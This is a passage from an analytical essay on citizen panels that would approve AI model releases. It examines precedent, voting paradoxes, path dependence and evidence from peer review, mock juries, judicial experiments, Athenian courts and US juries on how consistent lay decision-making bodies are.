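A newer model may soon overtake the one a panel has assessed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had led Epoch's index of language-model capability for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model had led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes in the lead since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. If a new panel were seated every three months, the leading model would change about twice per term.

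However, a change of leader may not mean much. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.3, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 161.0, with overlapping margins of error. The longer trend is better evidence of ageing, since GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, about 11 points below both.

Capability scores are also of little use for identifying which parts of a decision are out of date. A finding that a safeguard resisted every known attack may no longer hold once somebody discovers a new one. A factor such as "less likely than earlier models to ignore constraints" becomes less useful as those earlier models go out of use. The judgment that a model's ability to help with weapons counts for more than limiting access to vetted users depends mainly on values, so it could last for years. Panels might need to revisit it sooner if an equally capable model became free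 to download, since refusing one product would then protect people less.

A single expiry date would therefore keep some findings too long and discard some value judgments too early. The register could instead set a factual finding to expire when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or after three months if neither changes, and schedule the ranking of reasons for review every year or two. Expiry would end only the decision's force as a precedent and would not by itself withdraw a permission.

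### Voting on conditions or on the outcome

A panel can hand down a reason only if its members share one. This difficulty is known as the doctrinal paradox. In *The Many as One* (2004), Kornhauser and Sager illustrate it with three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge finds both, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds a contract but no breach. Two judges therefore find a contract and two find a breach, but only one finds the defendant liable.

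The same can happen on a panel of 24 if release requires that the safeguards hold and that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

| Members | Do the safeguards hold? | Do the benefits justify the risk? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 who accept both conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 who doubt the benefits | Yes | No | No |
| 8 who doubt the safeguards | No | Yes | No |
| Whole panel | Yes, 16–8 | Yes, 16–8 | No, 16–8 |

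The panel approves the release if it votes on each condition and lets the outcome follow, but refuses it if it votes on the outcome directly. This can happen even when members don't fall into neat blocs. If 65% of members accept each condition, and their answers on the two are unrelated, only about 42% accept both.

After a direct vote, the panel has no single reason to give. If it wrote that it refused because the safeguards were too weak, it would contradict 16 of its 24 members, and the same would be true if it wrote that the benefits were too small. Listing both objections would wrongly suggest to the developer that it must fix both problems. Fixing either one would win over the eight members who objected to it and produce a 16–8 approval. A later panel reading the refusal could not tell which ranking of reasons to respect.

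Voting on conditions gives later panels clear findings, but it makes release more likely than a direct vote does. Anyone who favours release accepts every condition, so a system that wins a direct vote also passes each condition. A system can also pass every condition without majority support. If there are three conditions and three equal blocs each reject a different one, every condition passes by two to one although nobody on the panel wants the release. A high enough threshold prevents this. With two conditions that each need more than three-quarters of the votes, fewer than a quarter of the members can reject each one, so more than half must accept both. But the panel would then refuse a system that 60% of its members support if the other 40% reject both conditions.

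The panel has to choose its voting method before it hears the case. Otherwise whoever words the ballot can choose the result after learning where members stand. The panel must also decide whether members who lose the vote on one condition should accept the majority's finding when they vote on the outcome. In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas*, a US Supreme Court case, Justice White voted against the result of his own detailed reasoning without explaining why. Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, thinks the vote helped the case of those who regard constitutional law as indeterminate. A panel could avoid such conflicts by having members vote only on the conditions and deriving the outcome from the totals.

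Changing the voting procedure cannot remove the paradox altogether. The political theorists Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that counts members equally and decides every question by the same method can guarantee complete and consistent answers to linked questions like these. A panel that votes only on conditions gives up the same-method requirement, because it never votes on the outcome.

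### Consistency in a body with many members

Panels can also be inconsistent when they have three options. Suppose one bloc prefers approval, then approval with conditions, then refusal. Another prefers conditions, then refusal, then approval. The last prefers refusal but thinks conditions offer false reassurance, so it ranks plain approval second and conditions third. If the blocs are equal in size, two-thirds of the panel prefer approval to conditions, two-thirds prefer conditions to refusal, and two-thirds prefer refusal to approval, so a majority would prefer a different option whatever the panel chooses.

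The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always avoid such trouble while meeting a few modest requirements. In *Ways of Criticizing the Court* (1982), Frank Easterbrook used Arrow's theorem to defend the US Supreme Court against critics who complained of inconsistency. He argued that demanding consistent decisions meant asking the Court to give up its essential institutional nature. He also thought that the Court's growing caseload and the way it selects cases together made divided decisions inevitable.

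Better reasoning by individual members would not necessarily make a panel's decisions more consistent. *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* uses a variant of Arrow's framework in which a judge's own preferences may be inconsistent. It proves that no voting rule meeting the standard requirements always makes a court more consistent when its judges become more consistent. Training panel members to reason carefully may therefore improve their judgment without making the panel's decisions easier to reconcile.

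These theorems show what can happen under any rule, not how often it happens. A cycle cannot arise if every member's preferences fit a single scale from strict to lenient, because the middle member's preferred option then beats every alternative. Approval, conditions and refusal fit such a scale fairly well, and in the example only the bloc that ranks conditions last does not fit it. Easterbrook's argument is a good reason not to expect perfect consistency from citizen panels, but not a reason to stop trying to reduce disagreement caused by the lottery, careless records or unequal briefings.

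### Path dependence and lock-in

Precedent can end a cycle by letting the earlier decision stand, but then the order of decisions affects the result. List (2004) studied groups that settle linked questions one after another, with each answer limiting the next. He found that under some conditions groups cannot avoid this path dependence, and that it gives people an opportunity to manipulate the result by changing the order of the questions.

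The two release conditions show how this could work across panels. Suppose three panels in a row have the same mix of opinion as the panel of 24. The first rules that a certain kind of safeguard holds. The second rules that the benefits of a certain use justify the risk. The third considers a model with that safeguard and that use. If it follows both precedents, it must approve the model, although 16 of its 24 members would refuse. If its case had come first, the panel would have refused, and the refusal would have limited the later panels. A developer with several products could exploit this by submitting them in a favourable order.

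Precedent can also make later decisions depend on who happened to be drawn for the first panel. Suppose 55% of the informed public supports each of ten similar systems, and panels of 25 decide by majority. A panel would refuse such a system 31% of the time. If ten panels decide independently, about three will go against the public majority on average, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If nine of them must follow the first, there is a 69% chance that all ten decisions match the public majority and a 31% chance that none do. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same either way, but strict precedent makes the decisions consistent, so they may all be wrong.

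A precedent would be more reliable if it took effect only after a separate panel, unaware of the earlier decision, had reached the same answer. In this example, two panels that agree match the public majority 84% of the time, compared with 69% for one panel alone. But the two would disagree in 42% of cases and set no precedent, and each confirmed ruling would require a second hearing.

### The case for deciding afresh

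Some supporters of sortition have reason to reject precedent even if it worked perfectly. In *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, Owen and Smith (2018) criticise a proposal for a legislative chamber chosen by lot, whose members would serve for at least two years and set their own agenda. They point out that in ancient Athens, a lottery assigned citizens from a pool of 6,000 to courts of between 501 and 1,501 jurors, which sat for a single day. Owen and Smith want a similar system today, with a lottery filling assemblies of 150 to 300 from a pool of 6,000. Each assembly would deal with one issue, and nobody would serve in two consecutive sessions. Rapid rotation and a narrow task hamper lobbyists and make it harder for a few experienced members to dominate.

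Owen and Smith discuss membership and powers, but their argument extends to precedent. They take from Aristotle the idea that democratic citizens take turns at ruling. A panel whose reasons bind its successors keeps ruling after its turn ends, and its members have more power than later ones only because the lottery drew them sooner. It also exceeds a narrow mandate, because it was convened to judge one system and its reasons now govern systems that nobody had built when it met. Lobbyists would have more to gain from influencing such a panel. As the register grew, members would depend more on the staff who knew how to search it, and Owen and Smith warn that handing more work to administrative bodies endangers members' autonomy.

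In *Rotation, task definition and an increased membership*, a proposal for a European citizens' assembly, Smith and Owen say that the public cannot hold juries chosen by lot to account as it can elected bodies. They would therefore limit juries to negative powers, such as sending a proposed law back for further consideration. A panel with the final say over releases already goes beyond this, and binding precedent would extend its power to later cases. Smith and Owen do not insist on complete separation between juries, though, since they consider letting former members set the agenda for later juries.

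Most of these objections are much weaker against presumptive precedent, which requires a later panel only to explain why it departs from an earlier decision. If panels publish their reasons, the next panel can examine them, which provides some of the accountability that Smith and Owen find missing, though voters still could not remove anyone. Later panels carry a slightly greater burden than the first, which has no departure to explain. Writing an explanation takes time and may give staff more influence over the text.

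Mild deference can even make decisions more representative, because an earlier decision is evidence about what the informed public thinks. Suppose again that 55% of the public would approve, and that learning of the previous decision moves each member's probability of approving five percentage points towards that decision. Two successive panels of 25 then disagree 26% of the time instead of 42%, and the later panel matches the public majority 74% of the time instead of 69%. If the shift is 20 points, the later panel repeats the earlier decision 98% of the time and matches the majority only 71% of the time. The size of the shift is an assumption, and only experiments can show how far people follow precedents.

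New evidence or a new safeguard clearly counts as an explanation for departing from precedent. It is less clear whether a panel may depart because it weighs the same facts differently. If it may, a developer can keep resubmitting a refused system until a panel approves it. Otherwise, the presumption becomes a binding rule, and a mistaken refusal lasts until the facts change.

A compromise would allow such a departure but require a larger majority for it, say 15 votes out of 25. Suppose 45% of the informed public supports a refused system, so the refusal matches the majority view. At least one of three resubmissions would then be approved 26% of the time, compared with 67% under simple majority. But if 55% support it and the refusal was due to chance in who was selected for the panel, each new panel would correct the mistake only 38% of the time, compared with 69% under simple majority.

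## Controlled experiments on panels, reasons and precedents

The disagreement rates calculated so far rest on assumptions about how divided the public is, how much panel members influence one another, and how much weight they give to an earlier decision. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by giving the same case to separate groups, or by changing one item in the file, such as a precedent, and comparing the decisions. Most of the people studied have been scientists, mock jurors or professional judges.

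### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how often two committees disagree about the same paper. In 2014 its organisers sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 organisers repeated the test without telling the committees, which disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

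| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Expected disagreement if acceptance were random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The expected rate of disagreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), assuming every paper has the same chance *q* of acceptance. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that, so the content of the papers mattered. But a paper that one committee accepted had only an even chance of being accepted by the other. The 2021 rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after reading the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 27%.

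The 2021 experiment also shows how much a second review raises the chance of acceptance. Each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, but 34.2% were accepted by at least one of the two. A second review therefore raised an unchanged paper's chance of acceptance by about half. For the real conference, the organisers accepted every paper that either committee had accepted, except four in which they found a fatal flaw. A refused developer who resubmits to a new panel would benefit in the same way, though the size of the gain would depend on how many refusals were close.

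Many of the disagreements concerned close cases. The senior reviewers who led each committee could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a grade. Treating those near misses as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. The organisers later showed these reviewers what the other committee had written, and received responses on only about half of the disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline; in 45%, they stood by the original decision; and in 7%, they thought the other committee had been right.

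The two committees also reached opposite decisions on 24 papers where each was unanimous. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. A unanimous release panel could likewise be wrong about a safeguard because no member asked the right question, so it would help later panels to see in the register which questions had been asked.

The two committees agreed least about ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the small overlap to uncertainty about what reviewers should flag. Citizens asked whether a release is "safe enough", with no further criteria, would face similar uncertainty.

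Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness, and a remainder that reflects the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation in scores after they corrected for harshness.

They warn that agreement doesn't prove a decision was good. Two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Seven years later, the scores of papers accepted in 2014 did not correlate significantly with their citation counts. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. The committees were apparently better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

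Committees also disagreed more often about rarer decisions. In 2021, they chose roughly 3% of the conference's papers for talks or special notice. If the conference had accepted only those papers, each committee would have rejected 89% of the other's choices. If release panels approve most systems, refusals would be the rare decisions and the most likely to change with a different panel.

The NeurIPS results do not show how often citizen panels would disagree. The reviewers were specialists, usually three or four to a paper, and the papers competed for a limited number of places on the programme. The two committees also did not always see the same material, since some authors replied fully only to the committee that seemed more favourable.

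### Ratings, sums of money and the wording of a question

Juries are closer to citizen panels, and American civil juries sometimes have to turn a moral judgment into a dollar amount. They do this when they award punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book on how juries set these awards, cites two identical claims against BMW before the same Alabama judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

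In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) looked for the source of such differences by testing 899 people eligible for jury service in one Texas county. Each participant read ten short accounts of customers injured by a company's product or conduct. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely the company deserved to be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The rest named a sum in dollars. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the method in less technical terms.

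These participants never met, so the researchers simulated a jury by drawing 12 answers at random and taking the median as the verdict. They did this for every version of every case, repeated the process 60 times, and calculated how well one set of verdicts predicted another. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of juries placed the cases in the same relative positions, and 0 would mean that one set did not help predict the other.

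A later experiment used juries that deliberated. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 juries, nearly all of six members. Each jury considered one of 15 injury cases. Members watched a video, read the case and wrote down a private judgment, then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous decision. Each jury had to name a sum and rate the deserved punishment, this time from 0 to 8. Within the time limit, 91% of juries agreed on a rating and 82% on a sum. The results below come from the 401 juries that agreed on both.

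| Juries compared | Outrage | Punishment | Sum of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 12 members | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Simulated, 30 members | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Deliberating, usually 6 members | not asked | 0.69 | 0.24 |

In both experiments, juries agreed much more about how bad the conduct was than about how much money to award. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the two scales. The rating scale had a maximum and labels such as "mild" and "severe" to define its numbers, while dollar awards had no upper limit and the instructions didn't indicate whether $1 million was a large or small punishment. Among deliberating juries that all gave a punishment rating of 4, the middle 80% of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million.

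Demographic background had little effect on the ratings. In Texas, people ranked the cases in almost the same order regardless of sex, income, age or education, although women were slightly more severe overall. Quotas on these traits would have done little to make such judgments more consistent.

Discussion pushed juries further in the direction they already leaned, an effect known as group polarisation. In the five cases with the highest awards, the typical individual award averaged $750,000 before discussion, and the typical jury award averaged $3.7 million. Discussion hardly changed the awards in the five cases with the lowest awards. About a fifth of juries settled on a sum at least as high as their most severe member had wanted. Ratings moved the same way but much less, rising from 5.1 to 5.4 in the most serious cases and falling from 1.8 to 1.5 in the least serious.

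Schkade and colleagues conclude that deliberation makes awards less predictable. This is true of the sums, which were spread about five times as widely as the jurors' own median judgments. The ratings support a milder conclusion, since differences between cases explained 53% of the variation in juries' ratings but only 34% in individuals' ratings. A jury's rating therefore depended more on the case than one juror's did, as one would expect from pooling six opinions. Exxon, which had an obvious interest in limits on punitive damages, paid for both experiments, though the researchers say it bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

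A release panel should therefore avoid open-ended numbers where it can. Questions such as "How many months should the company wait?" and "How large a group may use the system?" risk the same problem as dollar awards. A panel could instead rate the remaining risk on a labelled scale, and the founding rules could set in advance which conditions follow from each rating. Sunstein and colleagues suggest something similar for juries, with a formula to convert ratings into awards.

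They also found that people who see a single case tend to place it near the middle of the scale, whatever its merits, because they have nothing to compare it with. They propose several remedies, including having jurors rank the case against examples chosen beforehand. A precedent register could supply such examples even if earlier decisions were not binding. Suppose a panel judging Mythos 5.2 first read short accounts of three earlier releases: one approved easily, one approved with conditions and one refused. "Serious risk" would then mean roughly the same thing to this panel as to the last. Whoever chose the three examples would have considerable influence over the rating, so the rules should fix how staff choose them.

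Panels reviewing AI releases may not agree on ratings as closely as these juries did. The injury cases ranged from trivial to outrageous, which made it easy for two juries to rank them alike, but successive AI releases would often be much more similar. The correlation between two juries can be read as the share of variation that comes from real differences between cases. If the cases in the Phoenix experiment had been half as spread out in seriousness, and the juries otherwise just as variable, the correlation would have fallen from 0.69 to about 0.36. Two panels can also give similar ratings and still decide differently if the ratings fall on opposite sides of the approval threshold.

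### Two citizens' juries with the same programme

Organisers rarely run two full citizens' juries on the same question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes an exception, with one jury held in Manchester and another in Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The same two facilitators led both juries, and both received the same materials and presentations.

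The juries considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. Members voted anonymously on which of three imaginary systems to use for each of four purposes. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, system B explained them partly and was as accurate as the expert, and system C gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert.

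| Purpose | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

These figures combine the votes of both juries. The juries voted similarly on three of the four purposes but differed on job applicants. Manchester's members divided equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. If the votes had been binding, they would have produced a clear decision in Coventry but not in Manchester.

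The medical results fit the earlier calculation that panels rarely disagree when opinion is lopsided. The gap over job applicants is wider than chance would usually produce. Randomly splitting the 36 votes into two groups of 18 would produce a gap in support for system B at least this wide about 2% of the time. Across four independent questions, the chance of at least one gap this unlikely would be about 7%. Discussion may have moved the two juries in different directions, or people in the two cities may have started with different views. With only one jury in each city, nobody can separate these explanations.

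Agreement between panels was probably higher in this study than it would be in practice. The panels had identical briefings and facilitators, which removed differences that staff might introduce between release panels. The organisers also matched members to a national survey on comfort with automated decisions, and an attitude quota of this kind would help keep panels alike. However, most members had answered an advertisement on a job website, so they were not a random sample of either city.

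### Whether judges follow precedents

The experiments on precedent have tested professional judges, usually one at a time. The largest, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), involved 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each spent up to 55 minutes on an appeal in an international criminal case and also chose a prison sentence. The file contained the parties' arguments, a statement of facts, the trial judgment, the statute and a precedent.

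A computer randomly assigned each judge a precedent that went against the defendant, in the defendant's favour, or strongly in the defendant's favour. The precedent was horizontal, meaning it came from a court of equal rank. One citizen panel's decision would also be a horizontal precedent for the next panel. The computer separately varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the file suggested a short, medium or long sentence.

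The precedent had a barely detectable effect. Judges' use of the documents and their written reasons differed by country, but not according to whether the country had a common-law system, which traditionally relies on precedent, or a civil-law system, which traditionally relies on codes. The precedent's weak effect is discouraging for a register that only places earlier decisions in the file. But the judges decided a single case, and they might have given more weight to a precedent that resembled it more closely or that they had to address explicitly.

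An earlier and much smaller experiment suggests that legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant may have influenced judges instead. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the trial judgment differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. With only about eight judges for each combination of precedent and defendant, the study could have missed a modest effect of precedent.

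Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges, in their written reasons, discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. A reader who had only the opinions would have concluded that precedent guided the decisions.

*Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021) found the reverse in China. Precedent seemed to have a significant influence on the judges tested, even though Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment and most had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role. The judges in the experiment spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes and usually read the cases first, but rarely mentioned the cases in their reasons.

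The American and Chinese results do not show how strongly precedent affects decisions, and both make it unsafe to infer its influence from citations. A November panel that cites the September refusal may have followed it, or may have decided on other grounds and cited it as support. Measuring the effect requires varying the precedent and seeing whether the outcome changes.

*A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) found that Wikipedia articles written by law students about decided cases led judges to cite those cases more often and influenced the wording of their opinions. The experiment does not show that the articles changed who won or lost any case, but it does show that whoever summarises past cases can influence which ones later decision-makers discuss, and in what terms. In a release system, the staff who write the register entries would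 have that influence.

### Reasons before and after a decision

Experiments with Chinese judges found that requiring decision-makers to give reasons can improve their decisions, but can also only prompt them to find a respectable justification.

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, exposed judges to potentially biasing information about a defendant. Some had to write down their reasons before deciding, and the others went straight to the decision. The information affected the first group significantly less. In a second study, making judges wait and think before deciding had a similar effect, so the pause may matter as much as the writing. In a third study, delegating the reason writing to someone else, as some judges do with law clerks, reinforced the bias.

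Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed that legally irrelevant facts could sway serving judges, and found that judges may then use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. A biased decision can therefore come with an opinion that looks sound, so checking whether the opinion is well argued may not reveal the bias.

These results favour having citizen panel members write their own reasons before the final vote, even if only in a few lines. Having a secretariat draft the reasons after the vote would save members time, but it would remove the step that seems to improve decisions. The secretariat could still turn the members' notes into a readable text, and outsiders could use the notes to check whether the published reasons were the ones members had in mind when they voted.

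Giving reasons can also change the kind of decision people make. *Judicial decision making*, Bar-Ilan University's account of one researcher's experiments, reports that judges who gave written justifications tended to follow formal legal rules more closely and rely less on their own sense of fairness. Following rules more closely would probably make panels more predictable, but a society that asks citizens to judge whether a risk is worth taking may not want them to set their sense of fairness aside.

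These studies support written reasons as a way to reach better decisions, but none measured whether reasons make separate decision-makers agree more often, so that effect is still unknown. Less bias does not guarantee less disagreement, since panels may agree because they share a bias.

### How far the evidence applies to citizen panels

*Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, a 2025 review, argues that only fairly realistic experiments on real judges are likely to reveal how judges behave in court. Most of the evidence shows that lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks, so citizens may not respond to precedent as judges do. Judges' training and professional habits may make them confident enough to disregard a decision from a court of equal rank. Citizens new to the subject might rely more heavily on an earlier panel's decision, or might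 not see why it should concern them.

The setting also differs, since the judges worked alone for about an hour and a release panel would deliberate for days. A judge who overlooks a precedent has nobody to point it out, but on a panel any member could raise it. Discussion could then strengthen the precedent's influence or bring out a good reason to depart from it. The mock juries did deliberate, but only for half an hour each time and without expert witnesses to question.

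The decisions in these experiments also had no legal consequences, whereas a real release panel would face news coverage, pressure from the developer and the possibility of serious harm. Its members would depend on staff and experts for nearly everything they knew about the system, while a juror in an injury case can draw on everyday experience with cars, medicines and careless employers.

### The missing experiment

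A direct test would give the same release file to several citizen panels, some with a precedent register and some without. The test could run in two stages.

In the first stage, organisers would draw panels by the same lottery and give every panel the same files and evidence, with no information about earlier decisions. The files would range from a release that almost everyone would approve to one that divides opinion. Organisers would assign facilitators at random, so that they could separate the facilitators' effect from the effect of who was drawn. Members would vote privately before and after discussion, and each panel would write reasons. This stage would measure how often panels disagree by chance and how much discussion adds to that disagreement.

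For the second stage, organisers would pick a file on which the first panels had split. They would then have a genuine approval and a genuine refusal of the same system, each with reasons that ordinary citizens had written. New panels would judge that system with one of these additions to the file:

- no earlier decision
- the approval, with its reasons
- the refusal, with its reasons
- the approval or the refusal, without reasons

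If panels that read the approval approve more often than panels that read the refusal, precedent has an effect. Comparing them with panels that saw only an outcome would show how much of the effect comes from the reasons. Every panel sees the same evidence about the system, so a strong effect would also suggest that whichever panel sat first was deciding later cases.

Organisers should therefore include a revised file in which the developer has repaired the safeguard that worried the refusing panel. A useful register would lead panels to follow the refusal when nothing relevant has changed and reconsider it when something has. If panels followed the refusal equally often in both cases, the register would be making their decisions more consistent but their judgment worse.

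The experiment could also test whether members distinguish precedents honestly. Some members would rate how closely an earlier case resembles the new one before learning its outcome, and others afterwards. If supporters of release rate a refused case as less similar when they know the outcome, their preferences are shaping the comparison. In that case, panels should settle which precedents are relevant before learning their outcomes.

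The main obstacle is the number of panels needed. In the earlier example, 55% of the informed public would approve, and a precedent moves each member's probability of approving by five percentage points. Panels of 25 would then approve 85% of the time after reading an approval and 50% after reading a refusal. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 28 panels in each of the two groups, or 1,400 people. Van der Veer and colleagues paid each juror £500 for five days, plus £25 in expenses. Paying 1,400 people the same amount would cost £735,000, not counting the other groups, staff or venues.

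A cheaper pilot could end with the private vote that members cast after reading the file and before discussing it. About 780 people, half reading the approval and half the refusal, would be enough to detect the same five-point shift. The pilot could also compare different ways of writing a register entry before anyone paid for full panels. It would not measure the effect of discussion, which among the Phoenix juries was small for ratings and very large for sums of money.

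## Courts and juries of changing lay members without precedent

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, but courts have long relied on lay people who serve briefly and need not follow earlier groups' decisions. Two juries rarely hear the same case, so court records are a poor way to measure how often juries would disagree by chance. The records do show how such bodies behave over many years and under real pressure.

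### The popular courts of Athens

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athenians took most lawsuits to juries of several hundred citizens or more, chosen by lot. The jurors heard speeches from both sides and voted by secret ballot the same day. They held no formal discussion and gave no reasons.

Athens had no binding precedent either, but Adriaan Lanni (2013) notes in *Athenian Law* that litigants in the surviving speeches often mentioned past verdicts. A speaker could tell the jury who had won an earlier case, but he had to supply the reason himself. Citizen panels without a precedent register would probably hear similar arguments. A developer would point to a rival's approved model, critics to a refused one, and each side would explain the earlier decision in whatever way suited it.

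Lanni argues in *Law and Justice in the Courts of Classical Athens* that the Athenians saw the advantages of consistency and predictability but in most cases preferred to let jurors judge as they saw fit. Speakers in the popular courts therefore used material that a modern court would exclude as irrelevant, a practice Lanni (2005) examines in *Relevance in Athenian Courts*. Some historians conclude that law mattered little and that trials were mainly contests for prestige between wealthy rivals.

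Lanni's reply rests partly on a comparison between courts. Speakers in the special homicide courts kept closer to the legal question than speakers in the popular courts, even when the popular court was hearing a case involving a killing, so the difference came from the type of court and not the subject. The maritime courts, which served the foreign merchants on whom Athenian trade depended, also needed predictable verdicts. They heard only disputes about written contracts, and speakers argued more from the contract's wording.

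The Athenians could make verdicts more predictable by narrowing the question each jury decided, without binding any jury to an earlier verdict. A release panel could do the same by asking whether a safeguard meets a written standard instead of whether the release is wise overall.

In *Social Norms in the Courts of Ancient Athens*, Lanni argues that judging each case as a whole also helped to keep order in a city with little official law enforcement. Litigants had a reason to uncover their opponents' past misconduct, and jurors could punish behaviour that nobody had prosecuted at the time. A release panel with the same freedom could consider a developer's broken promises. Two nearly identical systems might then get different decisions because one company had a worse record. Those decisions would be consistent if the panel said that the record mattered, but without written reasons the difference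 would look random.

The speeches show what litigants expected to persuade a jury. How much consistency Athens gave up is unknown, because the speeches do not show how often a second jury would have reached a different verdict.

### How far size makes up for precedent

The binomial calculation suggests that the lack of precedent may have caused little inconsistency between panels, since two panels of 501 rarely disagree unless opinion is close to evenly split. Athenian jurors came closer to the independent voting it assumes than a modern panel would, because they did not deliberate. A very large panel can therefore provide some of the consistency that precedent provides, because a second panel would usually give the same answer even if it knew nothing of the first.

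This holds only if both panels hear the same case presented in the same way. In Athens the outcome could depend on how well each side spoke, so a second trial with a better speaker would have been like a second panel with a different briefing. A large panel does not prevent this, and it also gives a developer little help in planning. Five hundred people may reliably refuse a new kind of system, but without written reasons from earlier decisions, the developer learns this only after building it.

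Lanni cites an estimate that Athens needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors on each of 175 to 225 court days a year, or about 260,000 to 450,000 days of service. A release panel of 501 people sitting for five days would need about 2,500 days. The number of people is therefore less of an obstacle than the work. Athenian jurors only had to listen and vote, but members of a release panel must question experts, and 501 people can do that only in small groups or through a few spokespeople.

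### Who turned up for jury duty in Florida

Chance matters more when a jury is small. Florida tries most felonies, its more serious crimes, before six jurors. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) studied felony trials held there between 2000 and 2010. It compared jury pools, the groups of residents from which lawyers help select juries, because the make-up of the pools varied from day to day in a way that was close to random. Comparing the juries themselves would have been misleading, because lawyers may choose jurors differently in different kinds of case.

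Juries selected from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one black member, the gap disappeared. Verdicts therefore depended partly on which residents the court happened to call. A black member of the pool may have made a difference even without sitting on the jury, because the pool's make-up could have affected which white jurors the lawyers chose.

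The Florida result qualifies the finding that mock jurors in Texas ranked injury cases almost identically whatever their background. A trait that makes little difference in most cases may matter a great deal in cases that concern it directly. If a panel were reviewing a face-recognition system that made more errors on people with darker skin, a racial quota for the panel could improve consistency more than the Texas experiment suggests.

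A plain lottery often leaves out small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly drawn panel of six will have no member from it 74% of the time. The figure falls to 28% for a panel of 25 and to less than 1% for a panel of 101. Reserving a seat guarantees the group a member at any panel size. However, a single member has less power on a majority-rule release panel than on a Florida jury, which must be unanimous to convict. One juror can block a conviction, while one panel member can only try to persuade the others.

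### How a federal grand jury approves a charge

A trial jury decides a case once, but an American grand jury hears one request after another for permission to proceed, which makes it more like a release panel. The US Constitution requires the federal government to obtain a grand jury's approval before trying anyone for a felony, unless the defendant waives this protection. According to Just Security's *Zero Evidence*, a survey of rejected federal investigations and prosecutions, a grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, and 12 must find "probable cause", meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Approval is called an indictment, and refusal is called a "no bill".

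Members may serve for a long time. One Chicago grand jury began an 18-month term in June 2024 and had spent hundreds of hours hearing evidence by October 2025, according to WTOP News' *Transcripts show grand jurors dismissed for disagreeing with case against 'Broadview Six'* (2026). Polantz (2026) reports in *Grand juror called DOJ's controversial Chicago protest indictment 'a crock'* that the grand jury met every Thursday, but not every member had to attend.

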